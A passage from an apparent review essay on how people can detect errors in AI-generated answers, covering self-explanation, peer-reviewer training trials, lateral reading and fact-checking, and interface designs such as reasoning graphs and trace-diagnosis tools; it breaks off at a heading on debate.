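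Self-explanation could even make a false line more convincing. A reader who has to explain why a heat pump has an efficiency of 4.0 might say that it moves heat instead of making it. That is true and explains why the figure can be greater than 1, but it doesn't show that 4.0 is right for this house. Hodds and colleagues cite the psychologist Alexander Renkl, who argued that self-explanations are often faulty. Readers of an AI's answer should therefore ask what would show that a line is wrong, as well as why it might be right.

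Proofs are also unusually well suited to self-explanation. Each claim in a proof should follow from earlier claims, definitions or established results, so a competent reader can work out the explanation by thinking. Hodds and colleagues point out that readers of a biology text can't routinely deduce new facts from the ones on the page. An AI's answer about heating or medicine usually mixes deductions with facts that the reader can't deduce. Self-explanation should help most with the deductions. For the facts, it can at best help the reader identify which ones to look up.

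Practice with feedback also requires someone who knows where the mistakes are. This requirement is easy to meet when a teacher has planted them, but harder with reasoning taken from real life. Inglis and Alcock found that even mathematicians sometimes seemed to disagree about whether a short proof was valid.

### Whether training helps peer reviewers

A study of peer reviewers, who assess papers for a journal before publication, tested detection more directly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned reviewers at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers. Reviewers assessed one paper before the training, another two to three months after it, and the last about six months later.

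Before training, 607 peer reviewers found an average of only 2.58 of the nine major errors in a paper (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*). In the next paper they read, untrained reviewers found 2.13 errors, those who had attended a workshop found 2.96, and those who had used a self-taught package found 3.14. Trained reviewers found about one more error than untrained reviewers, but still missed about two-thirds of the errors.

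By the last paper, the advantage had shrunk to between half and two-thirds of an error and was no longer statistically significant. The trained groups had not got worse, but the untrained group had risen to 2.71. Its members may have learned from practice alone, or the errors in that paper may have been easier to find.

All the test papers were badly flawed, so Schroter and colleagues could not measure how often reviewers rejected sound ones. This is a serious gap, because training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Soon after training, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejecting the paper they read, compared with 76% of the untrained group. For the last paper, the figures were 91% and 74%. Rejection was the right answer each time, but reviewers who had only become harsher would also have rejected more papers. The higher rejection rate lasted longer than any clear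 advantage in finding errors.

However, counting errors may understate what reviewers achieved. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper, which is sensible for someone who only wants to know whether a conclusion stands. Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, meaning that the researchers did not really leave group assignment to chance. A trial's conclusion depends on random assignment, because without it any difference in results could come from differences between the groups. Schroter and colleagues found that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had identified this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject.

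The reviewers were poor judges of how much they had learned. Of the 141 workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% expected their reviews to improve. But on a five-point scale of review quality, the workshop group scored only 0.16 points higher than the untrained group. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 would be enough to matter to editors.

Supporters of practice could reply that a one-day workshop is too short, or that reviewers need to know exactly which errors they missed. Existing trials don't settle whether such feedback would help. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled the *BMJ* trial with others and found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the results varied widely and all the trials had a high risk of bias from reviewers dropping out. In two of the comparisons,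 the feedback was a copy of the editor's rating of the review, which doesn't tell reviewers what they missed.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, concludes from ten studies that training peer reviewers may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. It also finds that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how completely papers report their methods and results.

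Reviewers seem to judge reporting more accurately when they have to work through a checklist. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a randomised trial completed an online module and then each used a checklist tool to assess one manuscript. They judged an average of 6.39 out of nine items correctly, compared with 5.03 for the usual peer-review process on the same manuscripts.

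This study also counted false alarms. The newcomers flagged 84% of the inadequately reported items, but also 37% of the adequate ones. The usual reviewers flagged 19% and 20%. That gives a d′ of about 1.3 for the newcomers and about zero for the usual reviewers, so the tool didn't just make people flag more items. The comparison is unfair to the usual reviewers if they noticed gaps without mentioning them. The task was also easier than checking reasoning, because the newcomers were looking for missing or altered information rather than false claims. Since they had the tool in front of them, the result doesn't show what they would have caught without it.

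### Practice with AI partners and AI answers

In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 46 students two weeks of practice in reading research papers. Each student read six short papers, answered at least 18 critical questions about them, and revised the answers. Some students revised after comments from an AI agent playing a researcher from another discipline, and others after comments from several such agents. The rest received only a standard written reminder to improve their answers.

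Before and after the two weeks, the students answered set questions on a paper they had not read, and four doctoral students graded the answers for qualities such as use of evidence and attention to assumptions. Scores rose by 1.18 standard deviations in the group with one agent and 1.28 in the group with several. The group with no agent did not improve significantly overall. All three groups had practised, so the agents' comments probably caused the improvement. This gives some support to the view that practice needs specific feedback, although each group had only 15 or 16 students. The effect sizes compare each group with its own earlier scores, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.95 that Hodds and colleagues found between trained and untrained students.

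But the students were not looking for planted errors. Some questions asked, for example, what a paper's findings might imply for future research, and a student could answer that well without noticing that the findings were wrong. Fang and colleagues therefore have no hit rate or false alarm rate to report. They also gave the final test within three days of the end of training, which was too soon to tell whether the gains lasted.

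Ait Maalem Lahcen (2026), who teaches mathematics at the University of Central Florida, proposes exercises that deal directly with AI output: step-checking with reflection, error analysis and dual-method verification. He appeals to research-based principles to support the strategy but reports no results from students, so for now only the paper-reading programme has outcome data.

Students could also use dual-method verification, which means solving the same problem a second way. For example, Claude used repeated division to find that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A student could instead split the numbers into primes, 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, and multiply the ones they share, 3 and 7. If the two methods gave different answers, the student would know that there was a mistake but would still need to check the steps to find it.

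### A sample exercise

The following exercise is our own construction, and nobody has tested it. A gardener asks an AI system whether a tank of rainwater will last through 60 dry days. The tank is covered and supplies only the garden, and students may assume that the gardener's measurements are correct. The reply is:

1. The tank holds 10,000 litres and is full.
2. The garden covers 80 square metres and needs 5 litres per square metre at each watering, so each watering takes 400 litres.
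3. Watering every three days for 60 days means 20 waterings.
4. These take 8,000 litres, so the water will last.

The instructor prepares four versions:

| Version | Change to the reply | Water needed | Water available | Does the answer stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 8,000 litres | 10,000 litres | Yes |
| B | Adds that a cubic metre is 100 litres (it is 1,000) | 8,000 litres | 10,000 litres | Yes |
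| C | The gardener waters every two days, but the reply still counts 20 waterings | 12,000 litres | 10,000 litres | No |
| D | The tank is only 70% full | 8,000 litres | 7,000 litres | No |

Each student sees one version, mixed in with replies on other subjects, about half of which reach sound conclusions. The student then:

1. explains after each line why it follows, or what else would have to be true. In version D, a student who asks where the 8,000 litres will come from has a reason to go back to the first line.
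2. marks the steps on which the answer depends and works out how wrong each could be. A full tank is enough for 25 waterings, so a miscount of one or two would not matter.
3. checks whether the arithmetic is right, whether later lines agree with earlier ones, and whether the answer needs anything that the reply leaves out.
4. accepts or rejects the answer, and names the step responsible for any rejection.

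The instructor gives feedback on the verdict and the named step separately. A student who rejects version B because of the cubic metre has found a real mistake but reached the wrong verdict. One who rejects version C because gardens usually need more water has reached the right verdict but overlooked the miscount.

The class repeats the test after three weeks and after six months, on new subjects and without the list of checks. If students have only learned to be suspicious, they will reject more replies like A and B as well as more like C and D.

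## The case for checking outside the text

The rainwater exercise lets students assume that the gardener's measurements are correct, but readers of a real AI answer can't assume that its facts are. Advocates of lateral reading would therefore tell readers to leave the argument early and find out whether anyone in a position to know agrees with its main claim.

### Why people have to rely on others

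This view rests on the philosophical claim that nobody can check much for themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. The layperson's reasons are evidence only that the expert has done the necessary work, not evidence for the claim itself. A chain of people relying on one another is therefore sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Experts rely on such chains too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not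 have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can raise an objection, but only experts can judge whether it is a good one, and the layperson may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right. This is awkward for advocates of argument mapping, because any cardiologist may be able to fill a gap that a reader finds in a cardiologist's reasoning. Hardwig does let laypeople reject an expert for being biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks these charges matter more when they come from laypeople, because other experts can test the argument itself.

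The same reasoning supports deferring to an AI system that knows more than the reader only if the reader has good reason to think the system has good grounds for the particular claim. Whoever set or measured a price or dosage has the evidence for it, and the reader can often consult that source in a minute or two.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Hardwig has little to offer when experts disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up that problem and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

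1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal qualifications
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

Novices have trouble using the experts' arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether they are true. The novice can still notice that one expert answers every point while the other never does. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts less weight on quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Chatbots reply smoothly on almost any subject, so a reader can learn even less from how smoothly they reply.

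Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. It isn't obvious how a novice could judge one, but a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who can't follow a mechanic's diagnosis can see whether the car starts.

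Philosophers disagree about how far this helps. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues for giving up the problem Goldman posed, but agrees with him that novices are very unlikely to settle a dispute between experts by assessing the issue themselves.

### What school science can't do

Osborne and Allchin apply this reasoning to schools in *Science literacy in the twenty-first century* (2024). They argue that the science people learn at school doesn't equip them to evaluate scientific evidence on their own, because non-experts can't spot flawed experiments, cherry-picked data or alternative explanations that the writer has left out.

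One example is an argument that N-95 masks can't control COVID-19 because the virus particles are commonly about 0.1 µm across and the holes in the mask are 5 µm or more. The argument depends on the premise that a particle smaller than a hole will pass through it. A student of argument mapping might well find that premise, but would need specialist knowledge to see that it is false. The viruses travel on much larger droplets, and the particles also move about randomly, so they tend to hit the mask's many layers of fibres and stick to them.

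Osborne and Allchin want schools to produce "competent outsiders", who judge whether a source is credible instead of judging the science. The outsider first asks who is making a claim and for what purpose, and then whether that source has the expertise or authority to represent the scientific consensus. Pupils would still learn the major theories and styles of reasoning, so that experts' conclusions make some sense to them. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, an earlier report by Osborne and colleagues similarly advised students to disregard a source that fails scrutiny, but also to consider whether a trusted source's claims are plausible.

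One example about masks isn't enough to show that people can't judge most technical claims. But even after training, the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors in the test papers, and school-leavers would probably do no better.

### How fact-checkers read

The term "lateral reading" comes from *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017), a study in which ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites while thinking aloud. One site carried an article arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs in the United States. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and its owner, the Employment Policies Institute, which described itself as a non-profit research organisation.

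One fact-checker uncovered this in a little over two minutes:

1. She looked at the article for six seconds, then clicked on the "About" page, which named the institute.
2. She opened the institute's site in a new tab, read its description of itself and decided that it was no help.
3. She opened another tab and searched for the institute's name.
4. She read the short extracts under the search results, skipped the first four and chose a page that described the institute as a front group.
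5. She followed that page's citation to a radio story and searched the story for the institute's name instead of reading it through.
6. She went back to the original site, now knowing who had made it.

Checking outside the text takes some skill at searching. One historian tried to look up the site, but typed its name with a space in it and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She gave up and went back to reading the site's own research.

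In another task, participants compared articles about bullying from two similarly named medical bodies. One was the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members. The other was a splinter group with a few hundred members that formed to oppose adoption by same-sex couples.

| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for assessing the splinter group (out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
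| Score for assessing the Academy (out of 2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the splinter group's page | 32 seconds | 88 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Score for assessing the wages site (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who traced the wages site to the lobbying firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Two historians and nine students never left the splinter group's page. Sixty per cent of the students judged the splinter group more reliable than the Academy, while every fact-checker chose the Academy.

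The differences are large enough to be convincing even with groups of ten. But Wineburg and McGrew mostly gave points for working out what kind of organisation was behind a site, which lateral reading is good at. They did not score whether people could tell which claims in the articles were true. A restaurant lobbyist may still be right about the price of a burger in Denmark. Readers who know who wrote the article have a reason to check the price elsewhere, but they still don't know whether it is right.

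### Whether schools can teach it

Short courses seem to change how students read. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) describes a trial with about 500 students at six American high schools. Half had six 50-minute lessons in lateral reading and related skills, and the other half had their usual government classes. By the end of the term, the students who had the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites. They still earned only half the possible points, so they must have started with about a quarter.

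*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, the researchers' summary, describes the trial as cluster-randomised, meaning that they randomly assigned whole groups of students instead of individuals. That makes it stronger evidence than Princeton's mapping seminar, where students chose to apply. The researchers also developed the lessons, which raises the worry about a founder effect, but the students' regular teachers taught the lessons. Andrews gives no false alarm rate, so some of the gain could have come from students becoming more suspicious of every site.

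*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar course taken by 2,278 school students in Canada. The students left the page to investigate 11% of the time before the course and 59% afterwards, according to *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation* in Canadian Teacher Magazine. The purpose of leaving the page is to find context, and the students cited appropriate context five times as often after seven hours of teaching, according to one of the American researchers in Education Week (2023), who adds that researchers in Sweden, Germany and Italy obtained similar results. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier successes with students from middle school to college.

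The evidence that people can learn to look outside a text to check it is therefore fairly good, and the courses are much shorter than a term of argument mapping. But these students were judging websites, not chatbot answers, and some of what they learned doesn't apply to chatbots.

### When the author is an AI

A lateral reader begins by asking who is behind a text. With an AI's answer, that question leads to the developer, and knowing about the developer won't show whether a particular weight limit or dosage is right. The system may have taken the figure from a government table, an advertisement or a forum post, or produced it with no source at all, and the wording can be equally confident in each case. If a company with something to sell wrote the original page, that interest still matters, but the answer may not name the company. The reader has to ask instead who could know the fact.

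Some answers include links, but a link may lead to a page that doesn't exist, that discusses the subject without supporting the claim, or that supports it only under different conditions. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references under the splinter group's article, and Wineburg and McGrew report that they took citations of respected journals as a sign that the article was legitimate. This was a mistake, because although the journals were real, a list of references can't show that the cited articles support the writer's claims. To check that, the reader has to open the source and find the relevant sentence.

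A reader who checks an AI's answer with a web search may still read AI-written text, because search engines often put an AI-generated summary above their results. The reader may need to scroll past it to find a page by someone with first-hand knowledge.

### Checking one factual step

Suppose a parent asks an AI system whether a child can go on using the harness in her car seat, and it replies as follows (we have invented the details):

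1. The seat went on sale in 2021.
2. Its harness is suitable for children of up to 22 kg.
3. Your daughter weighs 20 kg, so she can keep using it.

The following procedure turns the step on which the conclusion depends into a question that a *primary source* can answer. A primary source is the person or body that made the relevant decision, measurement or record.

1. Choose the step. The sale date doesn't affect the answer, and the parent can check the girl's weight on the bathroom scales. That leaves the limit, and any limit below 20 kg would overturn the conclusion.
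2. Write the step as a question that names the object, the quantity and the conditions, but leaves out the AI's figure. "What is the heaviest child allowed in this model's harness?" is better than a search for "car seat 22 kg", which will favour pages containing that number whether or not it is right.
3. Work out who would know first-hand. The manufacturer sets the limit, so the primary source is the manual or the label on the seat. A shop has probably copied the figure from somewhere else.
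4. Find the passage and read around it, checking the model, the date and the conditions. Suppose the manual allows 22 kg when an adult seat belt holds the child, but only 18 kg with the harness. The AI's figure is real but belongs to a different use of the seat.
5. Put the correct figure back into the argument. The girl is too heavy for the harness, so the answer is wrong, although she can keep the seat if her parents switch to the belt.

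One source is enough for a manufacturer's limit because the manufacturer sets it. The same goes for the wording of a law or the price of a train ticket. A measurement or forecast is different, because whoever made it could be mistaken or have an interest in the result. A manufacturer's figure for a heat pump's efficiency, for example, needs independent confirmation from someone who has measured the pumps in real houses.

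### What counts as independent confirmation

Goldman uses probability to show when a second source adds anything. Let *a* be the chance that the first source would make a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. Let *b* be the chance that the second source would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would agree if the claim were false. Then:

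strength of the combined evidence = *a* × *b*

The reader multiplies the initial odds that the claim is true by *b*, the probability that the second source would agree if the claim were true divided by the probability that it would agree if the claim were false. If the source is just as likely to agree either way, *b* is 1 and its agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman's examples of such sources are a guru's slavish followers and people who repeat a rumour.

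As an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader checks one chatbot against another, starting with even odds that a claim is true. The first chatbot would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Then *a* is 3, and the claim is 75% likely to be true once the chatbot makes it. If a second chatbot with the same error rates but unrelated errors agrees, it contributes another factor of 3 and raises the probability to 90%. But the two may have learned from much the same text or searched the same pages. If the second would agree 95% of the time when the first is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, *b* is only about 1.06 and the probability rises to 76%.

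Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle behind Goldman's objection is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. In practice, a reader still has to judge whether the second source would probably have avoided an error in the first.

Goldman describes two ways a second source might add support for a claim. It may have reached the claim by a separate route, such as its own experiment, or it may have examined the first source's reasons critically before agreeing. If three shops copied a seat's weight limit from one product sheet, they count as one source, and a laboratory that tested the seat would be a second. A chatbot that leads the reader to the seat's manual is useful, but the confirmation comes from the manual.

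### Inferences and new claims

Critics can object that looking things up settles facts but not inferences. In the argument about masks, for example, Osborne and Allchin dispute neither the size of the virus nor the size of the holes. A reader who looked up both figures could find them correct and still accept a false conclusion.

Looking up the conclusion would have worked better, since researchers have studied whether masks reduce infection. For questions of general interest, the reader should therefore look up the conclusion first and check the steps only if no good source covers it. But nobody has published a study of whether one gardener's tank will last through one dry spell. If the AI miscounts the waterings, the gardener can find the error only by counting them again.

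New claims are even harder to check against outside sources. If an AI system offers an original mathematical proof, no independent source has examined it yet. Hardwig's chain has to end with someone who has the evidence, so someone has to read the proof. Until then, a reader who rejects whatever lacks outside support will reject sound new results along with bad ones.

Advocates could reply that everyday answers seldom contain anything so new, and that most of the steps their conclusions depend on are facts that someone has already recorded. The weight of an encyclopaedia volume, the price of electricity and the limit on a car seat are facts of this kind, but they come from invented examples. The reply is plausible but doesn't yet have evidence behind it, because none of the research described above counted the steps that conclusions depend on in real answers and sorted them into facts, calculations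 and inferences.

Even if most of the steps a conclusion depends on are facts, most of the errors may be in the inferences. Suppose that 80% of these steps are facts, of which an AI system gets 2% wrong, and 20% are inferences, of which it gets 10% wrong. Every hundred steps would then contain, on average, 1.6 factual errors and two faulty inferences, so a reader who checked only the facts would miss more than half of the errors. Some of the facts, such as whether there are already atlases on the shelf, would also not be in any published source.

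## The case for changing what the reader is shown

Mapping an argument, practising on flawed reasoning and looking things up all require extra work from readers. Most people who use AI systems will never take a course in any of these, and many who do will not use what they learned on an ordinary question about a boiler. Some researchers therefore work on changing the display. They think that whether readers catch an error depends less on their training than on how hard it is to check, and that the designer of the display can make checking easier for everyone at once.

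### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) set out the reasoning behind this view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier studies had found that people accepted an AI's wrong answers at least as often with explanations as without them, and some researchers blamed fixed habits of mind. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed instead that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. Accepting the answer takes no effort, while in many of the earlier studies checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, which would explain why people often skipped it.

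Suppose an AI system gets 5% of some kind of question wrong, and each wrong answer costs the reader £40. A check that always catches the error saves £2 on average, so a reader who values their time at £12 an hour should spend up to ten minutes on it. A 15-minute check isn't worth making, but a display that cuts it to five minutes makes it worthwhile. If the system improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the check has to take less than two minutes to be worthwhile. Training could also make a check worthwhile by helping readers do it faster.

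Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments in which 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong answers less often. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer earned more money.

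The effect of money suggests that people had been accepting some errors they were able to catch. But anyone can see whether a path runs through a wall, while a reader who doesn't know how heat pumps behave in winter may be unable to check an efficiency of 4.0, however much they are paid.

### What makes an answer checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. An accurate account of how the AI reached the answer may be useful for debugging the system, but Fok and Weld consider that accuracy largely irrelevant to the decision.

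A useful explanation can work like a solved maze. Finding a route through a large maze can take a long search, but checking a highlighted route takes only as long as following it. The time saved varies from answer to answer. If the highlighted route hits a wall, the reader knows that the explanation fails, but another route may still exist.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. They looked for *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five results with explanations that let people verify the answer showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but people performed as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In one of those three, the explanations were written reasons for answers to logic questions, which are close to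 what chatbots produce.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already known, and it is easy to call an explanation verifiable once it has worked. The successes also came from tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, where a route or a passage from a trusted source is enough to check the answer. Fok and Weld say that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify. If so, better displays will help a great deal with some questions and hardly at all with others.

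### Laying out the steps of a calculation

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested four formats for displaying the kind of reasoning that language models write. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one format each and analysed the results of 125 of them. Each student judged ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and, after rejecting a solution, said which step they thought was wrong. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a wrong unit conversion or a missing step.

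One group read ordinary text. Another saw the text one step at a time with the important numbers highlighted, and a third saw it as lines of simplified computer code. The last group saw a graph in which arrows joined each quantity to the ones calculated from it. One problem asked for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A graph of the solution could run from 10 tiles and 6 inches to a width of 60 inches, then to 5 feet, and then to 50 square feet. If a step had turned 60 inches into 6 feet, the reader would know which two quantities to compare.

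| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The scores for judging solutions are hard to interpret because only one of the ten solutions each student saw was sound. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, better than the average for any format. With about 31 students per format, there were also only about 31 chances per format to observe a student rejecting a sound solution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 questions, which they thought would tire the students. But someone who uses an AI system that is usually right faces almost the opposite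 mix, and the study can't show how many sound answers they would reject.

The scores for identifying the faulty step are better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected every solution and picked a step at random would have been right only 14% to 25% of the time. Greater suspicion alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise in these scores from 66.1% to 85.2%.

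Zhou and colleagues also print the same test result for accuracy, for naming the wrong step and for time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004, where H measures how much the four groups differ). Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to give the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is especially doubtful, because no two formats differed significantly in time when compared directly. The separate comparisons between the graph and plain text still favour the graph on accuracy (p = 0.003) and on naming the wrong step (p < 0.001).

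The improvement may have come from features that all three interactive formats shared, rather than from the graph. The three did not differ significantly in accuracy, and all of them put the question beside the solution, listed the given numbers and kept one colour for each quantity. These aids let a reader see, without searching, that a step uses 12 where the question gave 10. The result may be similar to that of the trial by Dwyer and colleagues, in which outlines did about as well as argument maps.

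The students could also have solved these problems themselves, and nobody asked them whether an error changed the final answer.

### Finding a way through a long trace

A reasoning trace can have more than a hundred steps, many of which repeat or revise earlier ones. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that divides a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, reaching a first solution and checking it. A second AI model summarizes each phase, and the reader can click through to the original text.

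Eighteen people each used two versions of the tool and a plain-text trace, with a different problem for each. With the tool, they wrote better summaries of the model's strategy. They also reported a lower workload, though the difference was significant for only one version. One participant noticed that the second phase contained all the logic and that the model had solved the problem by the end of it. Noticing this helps a reader decide what to check, because in one trace 88% of the steps came from the later phase of rechecking and refinement.

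The tool did not make people better at judging whether the answer was right. Of the 18 people, 17 judged correctly with plain text, 17 with one version of the tool and 16 with the other. The tool also saved no significant time. The problems were easy enough that there was little room for improvement, so the study shows only that people understood the reasoning better and found it less tiring to read.

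Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, went further and had their tool, ReasonDiag, look for the errors. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the trace into sentences, picks out those that make a checkable claim, and identifies the earlier sentences on which each one depends.
2. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence for or against the factual claims.
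3. A language model translates each inference into formal logic, and a program called a solver tests whether the conclusion follows from its premises.
4. The display marks suspect steps in red and draws lines from them to the later steps that depend on them.

A reader can click on the final answer and follow the red lines back, which automates much of the denial test. A mathematics student did this with a 97-step calculation and traced the wrong answer to a subtraction where the model borrowed from the thousands column but did not reduce the digit. In another trace about a baseball player's statistics, a user noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without new evidence.

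Chen and colleagues tested the error finder on 13 traces in which people had marked the mistakes. On average, it flagged 80% of the real errors in a trace, but only 31% of its flags were correct. At those rates, a trace with ten errors would get about 26 flags. Eight of them would be correct, and two errors would go unflagged. When simply asked whether each sentence was wrong, GPT-5 found fewer of the errors (66%), but 43% of its flags were correct.

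Sixteen people then tried the tool and rated it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. Chen and colleagues had no comparison group and did not report how many errors the users found, so the ratings show that people liked the tool but not that it made them more accurate. One participant said that working out why a step was wrong still took a fair amount of reasoning.

### Sending the reader back to the evidence

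A display can also show readers where to look and leave the judgment to them. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each of the 24 images came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung, but gave no further verdict.

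When the recommendation was wrong, the card led people to examine the X-ray more, as Han and colleagues intended. People with the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for people without the card. They also spent 5.1 seconds looking at the image instead of 4.3.

But people with the card rejected only 56.5% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 51.2% for people without it. Each group made about 168 of these judgments, so the difference is about nine judgments. Han and colleagues do not claim that the card improved diagnosis, and they warn that more glances could also be a sign of uncertainty. Making checking easier got clinically trained people to look more, but they still accepted over 40% of the wrong recommendations.

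### Asking questions and making readers commit

Instead of giving reasons, an AI system can ask the reader about them. For the heat pump, it might ask, "If the heat pump costs less to run than the boiler, does it follow that the household will save money?" *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach. The study compared questions with ordinary AI explanations and with no feedback in 210 participants, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*. People who saw questions were better than either other group at recognising logically flawed statements, and they were keener to consult more sources.

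The summary reports this gain only for flawed statements, so people may just have become more suspicious, as with the *BMJ*'s reviewers. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* offers the method to designers as an example, but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and should be tested on a system's actual users. Someone must also choose what to ask. *Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy, inspired by Socratic questioning, that designers could use to generate questions systematically.

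Other designs make readers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Fok and Weld note that an explanation can anchor people who see it before they have formed a view, and committing first should reduce this effect. Psychologists call such devices *cognitive forcing functions*; another is a delay before the explanation appears. They make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, though checking it doesn't take less effort.

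Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions in 2021. Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people relied less on the AI's wrong answers, but also less on its right ones. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company that wants them to keep using its product. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's also works only if the reader has some way of reaching one. A homeowner could calculate the running cost of a heat pump before seeing the AI's figure, but would then be doing the work the AI was supposed to save them.

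### When the display leaves out the step that matters

Critics object that a tool that selects steps for the reader can omit the one the conclusion depends on. A graph of the heat-pump reply could correctly connect every price and efficiency in the reply and still omit the purchase price, which the reply never mentions. A neat diagram could also make the argument look more complete than the text did. If a language model draws the diagram, it may leave out the same things as the model that wrote the answer.

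People who build these tools have a reasonable reply. Chen and colleagues treat the flags as suggestions and keep the full trace on the screen. They chose to flag too much because a false flag only adds a short check, while a missed error may send the reader back to search the whole trace or leave them misled. Their solver also flags inferences that need an unstated assumption, so it could in principle flag the jump from lower running costs to saving money. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that their AI-written summaries may misinterpret the trace, and link each one to the original words. Readers who choose for themselves also miss things, as the *BMJ*'s trained reviewers did.

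The comparison with an unaided reader is fair, but keeping the full text available is a weak safeguard. The cost-benefit account itself predicts that readers will check what takes little effort to check. Flags reduce the effort of checking the flagged steps but not the others, so readers may well examine only the flagged steps. A tool that misses one error in five could then leave a careful reader worse off, if that reader would have found the missed error without the tool. To find out, researchers would need to plant errors that the tool fails to flag and compare how often people catch them with and without it. None of the evaluations above did this.

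### Debate

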